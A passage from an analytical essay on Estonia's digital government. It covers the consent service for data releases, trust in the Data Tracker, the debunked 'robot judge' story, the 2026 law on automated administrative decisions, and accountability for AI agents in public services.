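People use the consent service when they want somebody else to see their data. Suppose the woman in Tartu has found a new job and applies for a bank loan. The bank wants proof of her income, which the tax authority already holds. Previously she would have gathered the documents and sent them to the bank herself. Now the bank can request specific data, and she signs in to the state's service to authorise the release. The tax authority then sends the data to the bank over X-Road. Velsberg told Plantera that this cuts the process to minutes. The bank also no longer has to worry that she altered a document.

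The service records what she has agreed to. She can see her consents in one place and withdraw them, and the record can later be used to prove that a release was lawful. The July bill would make the service compulsory whenever a state or municipal database releases data over X-Road based on consent.

People were using the service well before it gained a legal basis in March 2026, after more than seven years of work. Velsberg told Government Transformation Magazine that the service had generated over 350,000 consents. The interview probably dates from 2024 or earlier, since only six agencies used Bürokratt at the time. The GDPR accepts consent as a legal basis, so the early releases weren't necessarily unlawful.

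The 350,000 figure is the number of consents, not people, and one person may have given several. It is evidence of demand, since a service nobody wanted wouldn't reach that number in such a small country. It is weaker evidence that people control their data, because a loan applicant who refuses consent may face a slower application or be unable to apply at all. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and whether it is depends on the bank still accepting documents that applicants send themselves.

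Velsberg describes the aim as giving people control over how the private sector processes their personal data. The bank-loan version of the service achieves less than that, because it lets people decide whether their data leaves the state but doesn't show them what the bank then does with it. Withdrawing consent can stop further releases, but the bank will still know what it has already read. Another use he mentions goes further, because patients can let a private company analyse their health data without the company holding it directly. On the genome portal, people who have donated genetic data can see their personal health risks after confirming that they understand these are predictions, not certainties.

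The July bill would extend the service to companies, and Velsberg helped to draft that part before he left government. A company could, for example, let a lender see its tax debts, or send figures to whoever prepares its sustainability report. Joining would be voluntary for both companies and databases. This would spare agencies the cost, but companies could share only the data that agencies had chosen to open. Voluntary joining also worked badly for the Data Tracker.

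### Whether people trust the state more

RIA lists greater public trust in the database among the benefits of joining the tracker, and Sepp and colleagues expect the bill to increase trust in how the state handles data. These are expectations, and no survey seems to have compared people's trust in a database before and after it joined the tracker, or compared trust between users and non-users of the consent service.

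One study of users is Blumenfeldt's (2023) University of Tartu thesis, *Avaliku teenuse Andmejälgija kasutamise kogemused tervishoiuasutuse töötajate näitel*, which examined health-care workers' experiences with the tracker. These workers can look up other people's records at work and their own at home. That makes them an interesting group to study but a poor guide to the general public, who can look up only their own.

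The Inspectorate's workload is no better as a measure of the tracker's effect. Kirss says that complaints and questions have tripled since 2018, to more than 3,000 inquiries a year, and that questions now outnumber complaints. People may have learned to ask, but the tracker's contribution can't be separated from the effects of the GDPR, which took effect in 2018; the money the Inspectorate later received for awareness campaigns; and the pharmacy breach, which frightened a lot of people.

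The planned expansion offers a good chance to find out, because some 300 databases are due to join in stages up to 2030. Researchers could ask people each year how much they trust particular registers, and compare the registers that have joined with those still waiting. A fall in trust would not always mean the tracker had failed, because if it reveals that officials at some agency have been reading their neighbours' files, trust in that agency ought to fall.

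## Keeping people responsible for AI-supported decisions

The Data Tracker can show the woman in Tartu that the unemployment fund looked up her earnings, but not how the fund decided her claim or who must correct the decision if it is wrong. Velsberg holds that AI-supported services must stay explainable and open to challenge. The best-known story about him seems to conflict with this view, because it describes a court in which a machine gives the judgment.

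### The robot judge

In a March 2019 Wired article, *Can AI Be a Fair Judge in Court? Estonia Thinks So*, Eric Niiler wrote that the Ministry of Justice had asked Velsberg and his team to design a "robot judge" for disputes worth less than €7,000. Both sides would upload their documents, the AI would issue a decision, and the loser could appeal to a human judge.

That description is the reporter's. The article's direct quotations from Velsberg are about government in general, which he wants to be "as lean as possible", and about AI making up for a smaller number of officials. Niiler only paraphrases him on the court project, saying that the system might need changes after lawyers and judges had commented. So Velsberg probably did discuss some court project with Niiler, but the article doesn't quote him promising a robot judge.

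The claims became stronger as other outlets retold the story. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* still described a project in its infancy. Tangermann wrote in *Estonia is Building a “Robot Judge” to Help Clear Legal Backlog* that the ministry had "officially" asked for the system. Vasdani (2019) covered it for the legal press within about two weeks, in *Estonia set to introduce ‘AI judge’ in small claims court*. Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* states that the ministry and Velsberg have already "developed and piloted" the software, and that Velsberg wants to "eliminate the human element". The article gives no source for that last quotation, which doesn't fit what he said elsewhere.

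The Estonian Ministry of Justice denied the Wired story nearly three years after it appeared. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), a spokesperson called the article misleading and wrote that there had never been such a project "or even an ambition" in the Estonian public sector. The ministry had supposedly ordered the system, so its denial is good evidence that no project existed. It is weaker evidence about what officials discussed in 2019, because the ministry did want to automate some court work.

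Its main candidate was the order for payment, a quick debt-collection procedure that accounted for about half of all civil cases. A creditor applies, and the court sends the debtor a demand. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the court issues an order to pay. If the debtor objects, the procedure ends and any remaining dispute needs an ordinary court case, so the software never has to decide which side is right. Estonia's code of civil procedure now lets a computer issue the order, without a signature, when it can check all the conditions itself. The University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026) describes this as a semi-automated procedure for claims of up to €8,000. The story of an Estonian robot judge may have started with this procedure, though nobody has shown that it did.

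The ministry also had two machine-learning projects, one to transcribe hearings and one to remove names from published judgments. It didn't rule out using AI to assist judges later.

### What Velsberg has said about human oversight

Velsberg's clearest early statement came in February 2020, when he told Philps that the unemployment fund's AI only recommends and an official decides. His answer was about job recommendations, and he doesn't seem to have meant it as a general rule that an official must decide every case. The fund had already been granting unemployment benefits automatically since October 2019.

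In the Tony Blair Institute commentary of May 2026, Velsberg accepts automated decisions and asks for clear law to govern them. He wants AI-supported services to remain "explainable, contestable and under democratic control", with an institution clearly responsible for each one. These conditions don't require a human to make every decision. But people need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it, and an official's signature doesn't guarantee that they will.

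### Who decides the benefit claim

Suppose the woman's former employer reported the wrong end date for her job, so her record shows 11 months of unemployment insurance contributions when she needs 12. The outcome depends on how the fund has divided the work between software and officials.

If the software only advises, it recommends a refusal and an official decides. The official may notice that the date conflicts with the employment contract in her file, but one who has a long queue and has seen the software be right hundreds of times may approve the refusal without opening the contract, leaving the fund with only nominal human oversight. European law partly recognises this problem. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another body draws strongly on it.

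The fund can also let the software decide and let a person overturn the result. The woman then receives a refusal that no official has read. If it states that she has 11 months of contributions and gives the end date used to calculate that figure, she can see the mistake, send in her contract and have an official correct the decision. If it states only that she doesn't meet the conditions, she has little basis for challenging it. In either case she has to challenge the decision herself, and nobody will correct it for a claimant who is ill, reads Estonian poorly or assumes the computer must be right.

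Under general supervision, officials review individual claims only when something draws their attention. They watch the overall refusal rate, check samples and change the rules when something looks wrong. They would almost certainly miss one wrong date, though they would probably notice if refusals doubled after a software update, which an official handling one file at a time might not. General supervision therefore can't replace her right to challenge the refusal, although a fund could sensibly have both.

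The real fund lets software decide and tells people how to contest the result. According to Nyman-Metcalf (2026), a law professor who surveyed Estonia's rules for the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, the fund began issuing automated refusals only in February 2023, more than three years after it began issuing automated grants. That order was sensible, because a mistaken refusal can leave someone without an income, which is worse than the fund losing money on a mistaken grant.

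### When Estonian law allows an automated decision

Until 2026 Estonia had no general law on automated decisions. Parliament authorised them field by field, in areas such as tax, land registration and unemployment insurance. The GDPR allows fully automated decisions with serious effects if national law authorises them and protects the person's rights. In 2019 parliament amended the unemployment insurance law to provide that authority. The tax authority uses similar powers to add companies to the VAT register and repay excess tax.

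People challenged some of these systems in court. In one group of cases from 2022, opponents of forestry decisions argued that the constitution gave no clear basis for using AI and that a machine can't weigh the circumstances of a case. The environmental authority replied that it had used only semi-automatic processing, not AI, and that officials had set the criteria and checked the results. The Tallinn Administrative Court was satisfied because unclear cases could move from the simplified procedure to a full one with human involvement.

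In a 2023 case about allocating school places, the court held that the authority is responsible for an algorithm's results if the parameters are factually wrong or break the law. It reasoned that somebody orders the software and sets those parameters. An agency therefore can't defend a wrong decision by blaming its supplier.

In its AI plan for 2024–2026, drawn up during Velsberg's tenure, the government promised a general set of rules, although an earlier bill lapsed. In *Arvamus Haldusmenetluse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnoule* (2026), lawyers at the University of Tartu objected to a new draft, which would have let an agency automate any decision it had the power to make, even one that required real judgement. They also worried that an AI system might give only limited reasons.

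Much of the later argument concerned discretion and vague legal terms, both of which call for judgement. An official has discretion when the law permits more than one outcome, for example when an agency "may" waive a repayment. A vague term such as "good reason" does not give the official a choice of outcome, but somebody still has to decide whether the facts fit it. The limits on automation changed several times, and the minutes of the Riigikogu's constitutional committee (2026) record some of these changes.

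| Version | Decisions involving discretion | Decisions involving a vague legal term |
|---|---|---|
| Draft criticised by the Tartu lawyers, February 2026 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bill before the committee | Only if a specific law permits it | Only if a specific law permits it |
| Proposal by the opposition party Isamaa | Banned | Banned |
| Committee's final version, June 2026 | Only if a specific law permits it | Allowed |

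The ministry argued that vague terms are so common in legislation that restricting them would block automation even where it could work well. The argument holds for many terms whose meaning the courts have settled. But a claimant who left her job because of harassment will want to argue about what "good reason" means, and the general law no longer requires parliament to approve automating that question first. Isamaa's stricter proposal lost in committee by six votes to one.

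Parliament passed the bill on 17 June 2026 by 46 votes to seven, with two abstentions. According to the Riigikogu's account of the sitting, agencies must explain to people how the automated procedure works, so that they know why a decision was made about them and how to challenge it. Under the committee's text, people also have a right to contact an official and be heard, and the agency must tell them so. The law is technology-neutral, so it covers simple rule-based programs as well as language models.

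The two may differ greatly in how well their decisions can be explained. A rule-based program can show that the claimant has 11 months of contributions and needs 12. A model trained on thousands of old cases may not produce a reason of that kind, and a general description of how the model works wouldn't tell the woman which fact to dispute.

Proving what an automated decision contained was also a problem. Judges at the Supreme Court wanted every such decision to carry an electronic stamp proving which institution it came from. Ministry officials answered that a decision often exists first as data in a register. A motor vehicle tax decision, for instance, becomes a separate document only when someone downloads it, and the system stamps it then. The committee required the stamp but made an exception for decisions that an agency may announce informally.

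At the same sitting, parliament passed a separate act that raises fees for appeals to the administrative courts by an average of 200 per cent and lets judges decide clear-cut cases without a hearing. People with little money can still get help with the fees, but others may decide that challenging a decision over a few hundred euros isn't worth it. This deterrent matters more when no official looked at the case before the decision was made.

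### Guidance for agencies

The law gives the woman rights in her own case, but it doesn't set out how an agency should choose, test or describe a system. Estonia has tried to address this mostly with guidance.

Estonia began surveying the algorithms in use across its public sector in December 2024 and has also piloted a transparency standard for describing them. The published description of Bürokratt illustrates how this can work. A complete set of such descriptions would do for algorithms roughly what the Data Tracker does for data access. It would let a journalist or a claimant find out that a system exists, which they need to know before they can ask about it.

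Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company, wrote the 2024 guidance *Risks and controls for artificial intelligence and machine learning systems* for the Information System Authority. An agency following it works out how it will deploy a system, which laws apply and what could go wrong, and then chooses safeguards. The answers depend on whether the agency sends its data to an outside company's model or runs a model on its own servers. This kind of advice is most useful before a system goes live, but the state auditors found that agencies mostly checked their systems afterwards.

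A guide to managing algorithmic bias followed in October 2025. Bias needs separate treatment because individual appeals are a poor way to detect it. If the fund's job recommender steered women towards lower-paid work than men with the same experience, each recommendation could still look reasonable to the woman who received it and the official who approved it. The pattern would appear only when somebody compared the results for large groups, so an agency relying on user feedback would probably miss it.

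The guidance isn't binding, and Velsberg's unit had no power to enforce it. An agency that ignores it must still obey the GDPR, the AI Act and the new law on automated decisions.

### From "not too soon" to "legal clarity"

Early in his tenure, Velsberg warned in Australia against regulating AI too soon, but by May 2026 he was putting legal clarity first among his foundations. Critics could accuse him of reversing his position.

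The Estonian debate suggests that he was talking about different kinds of law. In 2019 researchers at Tallinn University of Technology advised the government against a single, comprehensive AI law because they found that the issues had too little in common and much of the technology was too immature to regulate meaningfully. The government dropped the idea after the European Commission announced its own plans in 2021. Yet also in 2019, parliament gave the unemployment fund explicit power to automate its decisions. Someone who thinks it is too early to regulate a technology can still want a law on whether an agency may issue a refusal without an official. The legal clarity Velsberg asks for in the commentary is mostly of this second kind, since it concerns reusing data and automating decisions.

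The positions are compatible but still in some tension. Waiting has drawbacks even when the technology is young, as the Data Tracker's slow spread showed. The general rules on automated decisions arrived nearly seven years after the fund's first automated grants. Velsberg's later emphasis may simply reflect how often lawyers' doubts had delayed his own projects. It doesn't show that an early AI law would have helped, because a law written in 2019 could hardly have anticipated the systems agencies were using by 2026.

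### When AI agents do the work

AI agents make it harder to say who is responsible, because an agent can carry out a series of steps without a person approving each one. Velsberg contributed to *The Agentic State* (2025), a paper by former Estonian government chief information officer Luukas Ilves and co-authors. It describes a government in which AI systems perceive, reason and act with minimal human intervention. An agent might notice that someone has lost their job, collect their records, calculate their benefit and pay it.

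Requiring an official to approve every step would remove most of the time saved. So in practice, accountability in a government that uses AI agents would have to come largely from general supervision and records that let someone reconstruct what an agent did. Velsberg's 2026 commentary, which also looks forward to a "more agentic state", adds audit mechanisms and secure testing environments to his conditions.

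Research on public bodies casts doubt on whether putting a person in charge is enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the plan.

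Green's objection already applies to officials who approve software's recommendations, and it becomes more serious with agents, because someone supervising thousands of cases sees even less of each one than an official with a long queue. Supporters of agents could reply that agencies should therefore rely less on individual approval and more on testing and monitoring. That reply works only if an agency can show that its monitoring catches serious errors, and if the person affected can still reach someone with the authority to reverse those errors.

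In 2026, after Velsberg's departure, the Estonian government planned to introduce identity codes for AI agents. A code could help establish which agent took an action, but the law would still have to specify which person or institution is responsible for it.
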